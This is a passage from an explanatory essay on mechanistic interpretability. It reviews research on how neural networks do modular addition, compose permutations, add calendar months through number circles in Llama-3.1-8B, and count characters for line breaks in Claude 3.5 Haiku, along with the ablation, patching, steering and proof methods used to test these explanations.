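Nanda and colleagues found that their network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A sixth was prominent in the embeddings, but later parts of the network hardly used it. The formula with five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with waves of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in its activity.

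Ablation supported the fits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. In the MLP activations, keeping only ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, halved the loss. Removing those ten raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

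The network therefore relies almost entirely on these waves. But the ablations act on waves that the network has already computed, so they provide little evidence about how it multiplied the sines and cosines, or whether it did. Nanda and colleagues attributed the multiplication to the attention and MLP layers together.

They also studied how the circuit formed. Their network showed "grokking", meaning it memorised its training pairs early but answered new pairs correctly only much later, after about 10,000 passes through the data. By tracking the five frequencies, they found that the circuit built up gradually between passes 1,400 and 9,400, before performance on new pairs suddenly improved. The improvement never came without weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, or a similar constraint. This is good evidence that the circuit forms gradually, but another algorithm that used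 the same frequencies might well have produced similar measurements.

### The pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) described such an algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They compared two transformers trained with a modulus of 59. One had ordinary attention, which can weight the two inputs differently from one sum to the next. In the other, they fixed the attention so that both inputs always counted equally. Both networks learned the task and placed the numbers on circles. But the "clock" algorithm has to multiply coordinates of the two inputs, which Zhong and colleagues thought required ordinary attention.

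"The Clock and the Pizza" proposes that the network with fixed attention computes the answer from the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 8 and 6 is (−0.75, −0.43), at an angle of 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420°, which is equivalent to 60°, the position of 2. For 1 + 1, the midpoint is at 30°, and doubling again gives 60°. All pairs that add up to 2 have midpoints on one line through the centre. The points nearest that line form two opposite slices, which is why the mechanism is called the "pizza". Finding the right pair of slices requires only absolute values, each of which two neurons can compute because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

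The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. More generally, the two algorithms give a candidate c these scores on one circle:

clock: cos(w_k(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| cos(w_k(a + b − c)).

The shared cosine is 1 for the right answer, so the clock's score is the same for every pair of inputs a and b, while the pizza's score depends on how far apart a and b are. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart.

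| Measurement | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

Gradient symmetricity compares how a score responds to small changes in the first input's embedding and in the second's. A network that uses only the midpoint of the two embeddings responds identically to both changes, so its gradient symmetricity is 1. Distance irrelevance is the variation in the correct answers' scores among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by the variation among all pairs. A low value means that the difference largely determines the score.

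The researchers also removed all but one circle from the embeddings. The network with fixed attention then got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the inputs. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, but the clock formula explained 75%. Someone unaware of the pizza algorithm might have accepted the clock algorithm because of the 75% fit.

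The same network had three other circles in its embeddings, but on their own these gave only 16.7% accuracy. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these circles formed early in training to compensate for weaknesses in the main circles and later lost most of their function. If so, a circle can have a function while the network is learning and almost none afterwards.

As the researchers gradually reduced the influence of attention, the measurements shifted from those expected of the clock algorithm to those expected of the pizza algorithm, and some networks in between may have used both. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task had circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of the deeper ones. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

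### One family or two

Later work argues that the clock and the pizza are less different than they seemed. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, examined both kinds of transformer and also networks without attention. In nearly all of them, the total input to a neuron in the first MLP layer, before the ReLU, closely fitted

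cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where φ and ψ are fixed shifts. Over a wide range of training settings, they could replace these neurons with the fitted formula without lowering the network's accuracy.

Because the ReLU passes on only positive values, such a neuron responds to a stretch of neighbouring numbers on its circle. McCracken and colleagues compare the way these stretches combine to the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, it is one of 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves remainder 10 when divided by 13, it is one of 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both sets. Mathematicians call these evenly spaced sets cosets. A prime modulus cannot be split into such cosets, but overlapping stretches on several circles can narrow down the answer in much the same way. The theory implies that the number of frequencies needs to grow only with the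 logarithm of the modulus, and the number grew at that rate for both prime and composite moduli.

McCracken and colleagues unify the clock and pizza algorithms by leaving out the details on which the two differ. They say that quite different clock and pizza circuits could carry out the same abstract procedure, so their result does not contradict Zhong's.

A second paper by much the same group does. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the two transformers use the same algorithm in detail. Their reasoning starts from the neuron formula. If the two shifts are equal, it becomes

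cos φ (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ (sin wa + sin wb),

which depends only on the sum of the two numbers' points, or twice the pizza's midpoint. The inputs to all neurons of one frequency should then form a filled disc. If the shifts are unrelated, they should form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A network that had already added the angles by this stage would instead produce a bare circle.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and found the disc in both the pizza and clock networks. In each, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variation. The torus appeared only in a network that received the two embeddings side by side. Neurons in the clock network were also most active when a and b were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had considered typical of the pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that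 the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

This is strong evidence against a clock in which attention has added the angles before the MLP begins. It is weaker evidence that the rest of the computation is the same, because two networks can compute different things from the same disc. The first step after the disc is well understood from a derivation by Chun Hei Yip and others, which *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) recounts. If many neurons have equal shifts for the two inputs, and these shifts are spread evenly round the circle, a suitably weighted sum of their ReLU outputs is proportional to the pizza score. A disc should therefore lead to scores that depend on a − b. Yet Zhong's clock network showed hardly any such dependence, even with a single circle isolated. Anyone who claims that both networks use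 the same algorithm has to explain that difference.

### Two explanations of permutation networks

A permutation is a rearrangement, and there are 120 permutations of five items. Researchers have trained networks to take two permutations and predict the single one that has the same effect as performing both in order. The order matters because swapping the first two letters of ABC and then reversing the result gives CAB, while reversing first gives BCA. Permutations and modular numbers both form mathematical structures called groups, so networks might handle them in similar ways.

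Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a generalisation of the clock. The network stores a matrix ρ(a) for each permutation a and multiplies the matrices of its two inputs. It then scores each candidate c by the trace, or sum of the diagonal entries, of

ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹.

This product is the identity matrix when c is the right answer, which makes the trace as large as possible. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, so multiplying them adds their angles, and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the clock's score.

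For permutations of five items, their main network used a set of 4 × 4 matrices and a sign, +1 or −1, which shows whether a permutation consists of an even or odd number of swaps. Together, the matrices and the sign explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores. Removing the part of the MLP activations that matched the combined permutation's 4 × 4 matrix raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Removing the parts that matched the inputs' own matrices had no effect. The algorithm predicts both results.

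In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same task and network design but inferred a different algorithm. In their account, a typical neuron detects where one item ends up, for instance whether the two permutations together move an item from place 1 to place 5. The first permutation moves the item from place 1 to some place m and contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the neuron, depending on m. The second moves an item from some place m′ to place 5 and contributes the number for m′ with the opposite sign. The contributions cancel exactly when m and m′ are the same, which means that the item from place 1 ends up in place 5.

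If the total is positive, the neuron fires and rules out that outcome. The ReLU turns a negative total into zero, so the network needs other neurons with different values to cover those cases. The 25 combinations of starting and finishing places together identify every permutation. All permutations that move a given item to the same place form a coset, so Stander and colleagues call this a coset circuit. Some neurons used other, less intuitive cosets.

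In 128 networks trained on five items and 100 trained on six, more than 99% of the neurons followed cosets to some degree. Removing the other neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-item networks. Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, apart from the simple signs. They argued that the matrix patterns were a by-product, because values that are constant on cosets also tend to match the entries of a few matrices.

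Both groups had close fits and successful ablations, but the ablations could not show which account was correct. Although one group removed directions and the other removed neurons, each kept whatever was important under its own account, and the same weights largely fitted both accounts.

### A control for the interventions

Stander and colleagues also ran interventions designed around specific properties of coset circuits. Wu and colleagues later repeated these interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the only cosets available to these networks are trivial.

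| Intervention | Accuracy, permutations of five items | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two inputs' embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise that raises neuron inputs on average | 88% | 49.8% |
| Add noise that lowers them on average | 98% | 83.2% |

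Every intervention had the same kind of effect on both tasks. Stander and colleagues had emphasized that replacing ReLU with the absolute value sharply reduced the loss, because the matrix account did not predict this. But the loss fell in the addition networks too. Wu and colleagues explain the result with the identity ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2. The x terms cancel when the network adds up its neurons, so switching to |x| roughly doubles the useful signal, whether or not the network uses exact cosets.

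The tests could have refuted the coset account, so passing them is some evidence for it, but a network without cosets also passes them. McCracken and colleagues might answer that the addition networks use approximate cosets, so similar results are to be expected. They conjecture that all networks trained on groups use exact or approximate cosets, though they have not tested the many groups between modular addition and permutations. Even if they are right, the interventions would support only this broader idea, not the exact circuit that Stander and colleagues described.

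### A third explanation

Wu and colleagues found that the earlier accounts had each described individual neurons correctly, but not how the neurons fit together. In the weights of networks trained on five items, the team found five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, whose tips are the corners of a simplex. Multiplying any of these vectors by one of the 4 × 4 matrices gives a vector in the same set, so each permutation of the items also permutes the vectors. Networks trained on four items contained a tetrahedron.

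Each neuron, or small group of neurons, handles one of the 25 ordered pairs of arrows. For inputs x and y, this part of the network gives a candidate z the score

−Σᵢⱼ (bᵢ · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)bⱼ) ReLU[a · (bᵢ − bⱼ)],

where the b's are the five arrows and a is one fixed direction that all the neurons share. If z is the right answer, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is the permutation that moves nothing, so every arrow stays where it is. If the arrows have length 1, the product of an arrow with itself is 1 and the product of two different arrows is −1/4. The products of 1 would lower the score, but in those terms bᵢ and bⱼ are the same and the ReLU is zero. All the other terms add to the score or leave it unchanged. A wrong candidate moves some arrows onto others, which brings products of 1 into terms where the ReLU need not be zero. No wrong candidate can therefore score higher.

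The account also explains a finding by Chughtai and colleagues. Two different sets of 4 × 4 matrices can represent the permutations of five items, and networks learn one set far more often than the other. The smallest suitable set of arrows has 5 members for the common matrices and 10 for the rare ones, so a full circuit needs 25 neurons for the common matrices and 100 for the rare ones.

This simplex is part of a complete recipe for the weights, unlike the simplices among animal words, which appeared even for nonsense categories. Wu and colleagues rebuilt networks from the recipe, and where the account held, the rebuilt network always had a lower loss than the original.

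### Explanations as proofs

To judge the three accounts, Wu and colleagues adopted a method from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. An explanation should make it possible to prove that the network is accurate without running it on every input. The proof has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
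2. Find a lower limit on the margin by which the right answer beats every other answer in the idealised network.
3. Find an upper limit on how much the real network's scores could reduce that margin.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than the possible reduction.

Suppose the right answer leads by 5 points in the idealised network. If the real network could reduce that lead by at most 3, it must be right on that input. If it could reduce the lead by 6, the proof cannot count the input. The number of inputs counted this way gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy. That minimum has to hold even if the explanation is wrong, so a poor explanation only lowers it.

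Checking all 14,400 pairs of permutations gives the exact accuracy, so a proof is worthwhile only if it takes less work. The arrow explanation saves work because the idealised network has the same margin for every pair, so one run is enough to find it. The proof takes work that grows with the square of the number of permutations, rather than the cube as when checking every pair.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
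|---|---|---|
| Check every pair | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Proof from the arrow explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Proof from the coset explanation | 0% | not given |

These figures are for 100 networks trained on five items. The average of 50.4% is misleading, because the arrow explanation gave a guarantee near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that 45 of the 100 networks departed from their account, either because the direction *a* differed from neuron to neuron or because some pairs of arrows were missing. The average guarantee for the other 55 was 91.7%.

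Ablation had not revealed these departures. All 100 networks had both the matrix patterns and the cosets that earlier researchers had reported, so tests of individual neurons would not have distinguished the networks. A proof has to account for everything that affects the answer, including how the neurons combine. The coset account, for example, requires the two contributions to cancel for certain permutations but doesn't specify their sizes for the others, so the proof has to assume the least favourable sizes. The matrix account leaves the ReLU step unexplained, and Wu and colleagues could not derive a useful guarantee from it either.

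A guarantee of zero does not refute an explanation, because the guarantee also depends on how the explanation is translated into a proof. Wu and colleagues concede that their version of the coset proof may have set the guarantee lower than necessary. High guarantees also have limits. The time of 0.75 seconds excludes finding the arrows in each network, a fragile step that the researchers repeated several times, keeping the best result. They also tried to bound the loss, which depends on the network's confidence as well as its choice of answer, but got no meaningful bound.

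*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a philosophical framework for judging work of this kind, recommends compact proofs because they test accuracy and simplicity together. Gross and colleagues developed the method on one-layer transformers without an MLP, trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. So far it has worked only for very small networks. Even among these, 48% of networks trained on permutations of four items departed from the arrow account, as did 78% of those trained on the even permutations of five.

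Gross and colleagues identify small, patternless errors as the main obstacle. The real weights always differ slightly from the idealised ones, and most of these differences partly cancel. A hundred independent errors of 0.01 typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for the case in which they all have the same sign and add up to 1. Each further layer can enlarge this worst-case total, until it exceeds any margin. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical error instead. This might work for larger networks, but it would no longer guarantee anything about a particular network. Language models pose a further problem, because nobody can list all their inputs with the right answers.

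## How a language model adds months: the circle is there, but the sum is done elsewhere

Asking which month comes one to twelve months after a given month is modular addition in everyday words. There are only 144 such questions, few enough to list in full with their correct answers. Researchers can use them to test whether a large model adds by rotating around its month circle, as the clock algorithm does.

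### The first interventions on the circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for circles with a method given no information about the calendar. They used sparse autoencoders to break down the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B into candidate features, grouped the features that pointed in similar directions, and plotted the part of the activations that each group accounted for. In both models, the days of the week and the months formed circles in calendar order.

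A model can have the circle without being able to answer the questions. GPT-2 answered 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing. Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143.

Engels and colleagues intervened on the circle in the two models that could do the task. For a question such as "Two days from Monday is", they trained a linear probe to read the day's position on a circle from the five leading components of the activation at the word "Monday". They then moved the activation to another day's position on that circle and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day. The effect faded at around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day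 to the last word of the prompt.

The researchers also placed Mistral's activation at points inside and outside the circle. The model's answer depended mainly on the angle, as expected if the angle encodes the day.

These experiments show that a position on the circle is enough for the later layers to identify which day the question names. A natural inference is that those layers then rotate the position by the number of days to be added, and Engels and colleagues had some further evidence for this. After they subtracted everything that the starting day and the number of days could each explain separately, the answers also formed a clear circle in Mistral's later layers. They suggested that the models might use a trigonometric method such as the clock or the pizza.

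But a model that converted "Monday" to a number, added two and looked up the result would pass the same tests, because changing the angle would change the number and so the answer. The circle of answers would also appear if the model found each answer in some other way and then placed it on the circle.

### Where the inputs meet

Feucht and colleagues tested the inference in Llama-3.1-8B with questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They asked similar questions about weekdays and hours of the day, and gave the model ordinary sums for comparison.

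The model's mistakes were a first hint that it might not add months by rotating around the circle. When the number of months to add was at most twelve, it correctly answered all 66 questions that stayed within the calendar year, but only about two-thirds of the 78 that ran past December. A circle has no end, so rotation should be no harder across December than across June. However, questions that run past December also tend to involve larger numbers. The difficulty may also depend on the wording or the model. The Llama 3 8B that Engels and colleagues tested, with a different prompt and only month names as possible answers, missed one question in 144.

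To locate the sum, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which looks for the directions in an activation that carry one chosen quantity. It relies on the patching formula introduced earlier, which replaces only the part of an activation along the chosen directions, R, with the corresponding part of a donor activation. Suppose activations have two numbers and R is the single direction (0.6, 0.8). If the original activation is (1, 0) and the donor is (0, 1), their components along R are 0.6 and 0.8. The formula adds the difference, 0.2, in the direction of R, which gives (1.12, 0.16).

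In distributed alignment search, training chooses R while the network's own weights stay fixed. The researchers first specify what the patched model should answer if R carries the quantity they want. Suppose the donor prompt asks for three months after January and the altered prompt asks for one month after July, which normally gives August. If R carries the starting month, the patched model should answer February, one month after January. If R carries the number of months, it should answer October, three months after July. If R carries the finished answer, it should answer April.

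Training adjusts R to make the expected answer as probable as possible over 3,584 pairs of prompts. The researchers then tested the trained R on 512 other pairs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these 512 pairs for which the patched model gives the expected answer.

They repeated the search for each task, each quantity and each layer, always at the last token of the prompt. The clearest change came in layer 18. The table gives the accuracy just before and just after that layer's MLP.

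| Task | Starting point, before | Amount to add, before | Answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Ordinary addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

For months and weekdays, eight of 4,096 directions were enough for each quantity. After the MLP in layer 18, patching accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while patching the answer became effective, so the model seems to combine the two inputs in that MLP. In ordinary sums, the search was less successful at separating the two numbers, which may already be partly mixed by that point.

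If the model found the answer by rotating around the month circle, the circle should be present where the inputs meet. Using the same kind of probe as Engels and colleagues, Feucht and colleagues found the starting month's circle at the month's own token across the layers. At the last token, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although they could already patch the answer after layer 18.

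This result alone would not rule out rotation, because the probe uses only the five leading components of the activation and could miss a circle that accounts for little of the variation. In Mistral, the circle of answers became clear only after the researchers subtracted the contributions of the two inputs. An experiment in which rotation and ordinary addition predict different answers is more decisive.

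### Fourteen or February

Six months after August is February, and so is one month after January. If the model adds by rotating around the month circle, both calculations should end at the same point on it. If it numbers the months and adds, the first should give 8 + 6 = 14 and the second 1 + 1 = 2, and only a later step should turn both into February.

Feucht and colleagues separated these possibilities by patching between tasks. They took the answer from a month question at layer 18 and inserted it into an ordinary sum, using the directions found for both tasks. After a patch from "six months after August", the model completed the sum with 14. Overall, it gave the predicted total in over 60% of cases and never named a month. It also distinguished totals that lead to the same month, such as 9 and 21 for September.

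Some patches gave 114 instead of 14, and the 60% figure counts these as successes. The researchers suggest that the model never needs to represent hundreds for calendar questions, because the totals are always small.

Patching also worked in the other direction. Inserting the result of 6 + 8 into a month question tended to make the model answer February. Across months, weekdays and hours, such patches at layer 18 produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time, and for months they succeeded about as often as the unaltered model answers correctly.

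These experiments also help explain why the model often makes mistakes when the count goes past December, as in "twenty months after October". When the researchers patched from month questions that the model had answered wrongly, the correct total (30 in this example) still appeared in 63% of cases. The model had often added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month.

### Adding on the number circles

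The model does add using circles, but these represent numbers rather than months. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) had already found circular features for individual digits in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Moving a digit five places around its circle often changed the number as expected. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes numbers as lying on a helix, a circle stretched out along a line, and compares addition to turning the dial of a clock.

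Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary sums and found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a shorter account of the same work, explains how such circles can add 6 and 8. On the circle of period 2, both numbers are at position 0, so their sum is too. On the circle of period 5, they are at positions 1 and 3, so their sum is at position 4. On the circle of period 10, their sum is 14, which wraps around to position 4.

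Those three circles can't distinguish 14 from 4, because the two numbers have the same position on each of them. The circle of period 20 can, since 4 and 14 lie on opposite sides of it. All six periods divide 100 exactly, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle, which may be why patching sometimes produced 114.

The researchers next tested whether circles found in ordinary addition affect answers about the calendar. For "What is four months after March?", the total is 7 and the answer is July. To make the model answer June, they moved the activation at layer 18 to the position for 6 on several number circles at once.

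On average, this moved the answers to the intended target in all four tasks. The probes had never been trained on calendar questions, so they are unlikely to have produced the right month by accident. However, the researchers had to make each circle ten times its natural size. This creates activations unlike those the model normally produces, so the results are weaker evidence about what happens at the normal size. The results also varied between prompts. Steering largely failed for "Three months after January" but worked for most targets with "Seven months after January". Goodfire calls the resulting account "compelling, but incomplete".

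### The neurons that do the adding

Feucht and colleagues then looked for the neurons in layer 18 that write the answer. They measured how much of each neuron's output lay in the directions that carry the result of an ordinary sum, and kept those that scored above 0.4, a threshold they chose by eye. Only 28 neurons passed, about 0.2% of the layer's MLP. When they applied the same procedure to months, weekdays and hours, nearly all the neurons it selected were among these 28.

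Each of the 28 neurons responds in a pattern that repeats with one of the six periods, and mainly affects the circle of the same period. For "four hours after 18:00", the combined output of the period-5 neurons points towards 2 on their circle, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5.

Neurons in this model multiply two weighted sums, after passing one through a nonlinear function. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one sum depends mostly on the starting hour and the other mostly on the number of hours to add. In one of these neurons, the starting-hour sum responds when that hour is a multiple of five, and the other sum responds when the number of hours to add is 1, 6, 11 and so on. The researchers suggest that such neurons combine the inputs by multiplying them. The clock algorithm also needs multiplication, but these patterns don't establish that the neurons follow its formulas.

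The ablations show how much the model depends on the 28 neurons. The calendar rows cover additions of up to one full cycle.

| Task | No change | 28 neurons set to zero | All other neurons in the layer set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 15% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 20% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 16% | 4% |
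| Ordinary addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 3% | 0.5% |

Silencing the 28 neurons did far more damage than silencing all the other neurons in layer 18's MLP, so the damage isn't just a general effect of ablation. But every test left the other 31 layers intact, and the 28 neurons are sufficient only in the sense that the rest of that MLP adds little to them.

With the 28 neurons silenced, the model still answered 37% of the month questions correctly, well above the 8% expected from guessing. Something else must therefore contribute, and the ablation does not show what. Keeping only the 28 neurons introduced errors in ordinary addition, mostly with large numbers, so the threshold probably excluded some neurons with long periods.

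A smaller ablation silenced only the two neurons with a period of 2, which help separate odd totals from even ones. Probability moved from the correct month to its neighbours. This is the error to expect if the circles with longer periods indicate the approximate total and the period-2 circle distinguishes it from the numbers on either side.

Silencing the neurons also reduced accuracy on differently worded questions, though less consistently. Accuracy fell from 95% to 50% on another version of the weekday question, and from an already low 19% to 13% on a question about the month in which a pregnant woman would give birth.

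Weekdays fit the account least well, because it is unclear how the model numbers them. The patching results made sense only if Monday counted as 5. But steering worked best when Saturday counted as 0, which would make Monday 2. The researchers chose these numberings to fit the results and acknowledge that this part is "messy". The ablations still show that the addition neurons matter for weekdays, but the evidence that the model assigns each day a definite number is weaker than for months.

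These findings come from one model, tested only on questions that count forwards. Feucht and colleagues caution that other models may work differently, even when they have the same circles.

### Steering along the curve

Also in May 2026, an overlapping team reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) conclude that geometry in a network's activations is "not merely incidental". They too asked Llama-3.1-8B about weekdays and months, and also about letters and ages.

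For each possible answer, they averaged the activations at layer 28, near the end of the model's 32 layers, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They also drew a curve through the model's normal outputs. Each output is a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer and one for everything else. The distance between two such lists, p and q, is

d = (1/√2) ‖√p − √q‖,

which is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if they give probability to entirely different answers. When the model answers Monday, for instance, it gives Sunday and Tuesday more probability than Thursday, so the outputs for the seven days also form a loop.

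The researchers then steered the model from one answer to another, either along the curve through the activations or in a straight line. When they followed the curve from Monday towards Friday, the model's most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. When they followed the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and the most likely word was sometimes not a weekday.

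| Task | Match with output distances, along the curve | Match, straight line | Departure from normal outputs, along the curve | Departure, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The first two columns of figures are correlations between distances in the activations and distances along the curve of outputs. The last two measure how far the steered outputs strayed from that curve, so lower is better. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* traces both loops to the training text, where neighbouring days occur together more often. A shared origin could explain the correlations even if the activations did not affect the outputs. The steering experiments rule this out by showing that changing the activations changes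 the outputs.

Wurgaft and colleagues also chose a path along the curve of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, without requiring those activations to lie on the original activation curve. The resulting path for months followed that curve fairly closely, with an R² of 0.75, compared with 0.32 for a straight line. The path for ages followed its curve less closely, with an R² of 0.47, compared with 0.24 for a straight line.

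The comparison with a straight line somewhat favors the curve, because the curve from Monday to Friday passes through the average activations for Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. We would therefore expect the model to output those days along the way. Short straight lines from each day to the next would pass through the same averages, so comparing the curve with them would show whether its shape between the days matters.

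Gupta and colleagues found evidence that the curve matters little in the early layers. They steered the weekday in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" along a similar curve. At layer 28 the output changed smoothly, but at layer 2 it changed in steps, staying nearly constant around each day and shifting quickly in between. Steering at layer 2 also produced steps on the arithmetic questions from Wurgaft and colleagues. The smooth change therefore seems to depend on steering close to the output, where few layers remain to alter the result.

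The experiment also used sentences that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became equally likely, the activation stayed in line with one of them and moved towards the centre of the circle, rather than along the curve to a point between them.

### Carrying a value without calculating it

Both results can hold because a network can use a shape to pass a value to the output without using that shape to calculate the value. Suppose a small network has already worked out which day to name, by any method, and places its answer on a circle of radius 1 with the seven days evenly spaced. It scores each day by taking the dot product of the activation and that day's point and multiplying it by five, then turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, as a language model does.

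When we steer this network from Monday to Thursday along the circle, Tuesday and Wednesday each have a probability of about 48% at the halfway point. Halfway along the straight line, the activation is only 0.22 from the centre, so all the scores are closer together. Tuesday and Wednesday then have 29% each, and the other five days share the remaining 42%. Following the circle puts much more of the probability on the two days in between, even though the network doesn't use the circle to add.

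The experiments on Llama-3.1-8B suggest a similar division of work. The model represents the starting month on a circle at that month's token. At layer 18, it uses the number circles to do the addition, and by layers 22 to 25 it represents the answer on a circle of months. Wurgaft and colleagues steered at layer 28, after these steps. Their results show that the answer's position on the curve causally affects the model's output, but not how the model computed that position. The researchers leave manipulating intermediate quantities to future work.

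The model might still use the month circle after the addition. Some step between layer 18 and the output has to turn 14 into February, and Feucht and colleagues did not analyse it. The model could subtract 12, look up each total separately, or use the circle, on which 2 and 14 share a position. To find out whether it uses the circle, researchers would have to patch or ablate the circle in the layers where it first appears and check whether the model still converts its totals correctly.

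## Counting characters to break a line: a fit followed through to the parts

Llama's month circle carried an answer that the model had worked out elsewhere. In contrast, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, seems to calculate on the curves themselves when it breaks lines of text at a fixed width. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), who work at Anthropic, traced this calculation in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, where "manifold" means a smooth curve or surface among the activations.

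Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of limited length, so a model predicting such text has to predict a newline whenever the next word would not fit. In the researchers' main example, the limit is 50 characters, which the model can infer only from the earlier lines. The current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42 characters. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so a newline should come next. If the line had described element 50 instead, adding a space and "tin" would bring it to 46, which fits.

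A person can see how much room is left on a line, but the model receives only a list of token numbers, which don't show how many characters each token has. Yet when Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability by the third line.

### From token lengths to a count

The model first needs the number of characters since the last newline. Five attention heads in the first layer do most of the counting. Each attends to the newline at first and, after a certain number of tokens, shifts its attention to the most recent ones. One head shifts after about four tokens and then attends to up to eight recent tokens. Tokens average about four characters, so full attention to the newline suggests a count of around 16, and no attention to it suggests at least 48. The head also corrects its estimate if the recent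 tokens are unusually long or short.

The other heads shift at different points. Together, the five explain 93% of the variation in the true count, and eleven heads in the first two layers explain 97%.

The output of each first-layer head lies almost on a straight line, but the lines point in different directions, and the outputs sum to a curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six principal components captured 95% of the variation among the averages. In the first three components, the curve resembles a helix.

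A linear probe also predicted the count as a single number with an R² of 0.985. On its own, this result could wrongly suggest that the model stores the count along a straight line.

### Why the curve ripples

Activations for neighbouring counts are similar. As the gap between counts grows, their activations come to point in partly opposite directions, then become slightly similar again. Gurnee and colleagues call this fall and rise in similarity "ringing", and it appears as ripples in the curve.

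Ideally, each count would resemble its close neighbours and have nothing in common with the rest, but this would take far more than six dimensions. The mathematics of waves used earlier for the months shows what happens when there are fewer. Suppose the counts lie around a circle, and we keep only a constant and the two slowest pairs of waves, which need five dimensions. If the waves have equal weight, two counts separated by an angle θ have a cosine similarity of

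(1 + 2cos θ + 2cos 2θ)/5.

This is 1 when the counts are the same, −0.25 at 108 degrees and 0.2 at 180 degrees.

The researchers obtained similar ripples in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest. They also found ripples in Haiku's representations of table rows and columns. Ripples are therefore expected whenever many ordered values share a few dimensions, so they are weak evidence for any particular mechanism.

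One linear operation can slide Haiku's curve along itself, moving every count forward by about the same amount. This property matters more for the calculation, and most rippled curves don't have it.

### Comparing the count with the width

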